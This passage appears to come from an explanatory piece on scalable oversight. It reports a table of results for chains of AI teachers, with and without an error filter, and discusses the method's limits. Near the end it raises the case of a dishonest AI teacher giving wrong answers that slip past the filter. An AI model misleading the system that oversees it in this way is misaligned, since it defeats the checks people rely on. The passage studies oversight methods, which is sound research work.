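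| Training data | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model's answers | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Chain of teachers | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Smallest model's answers, filtered | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain of teachers, filtered | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| Correct answers | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

For the largest model, the chain added one percentage point without the filter and four with it. About 95% of the answers the filter kept from the smallest model were correct. These results bear on the question Leike and colleagues left open, since errors didn't overwhelm the chain and removing many of them at each step made it considerably more useful.

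But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers, and a principal may not have such answers for the work she most needs to oversee. The teachers also had no reason to mislead their students, so their mistakes were honest. A dishonest teacher might give wrong answers that the filter had not learned to recognise.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.
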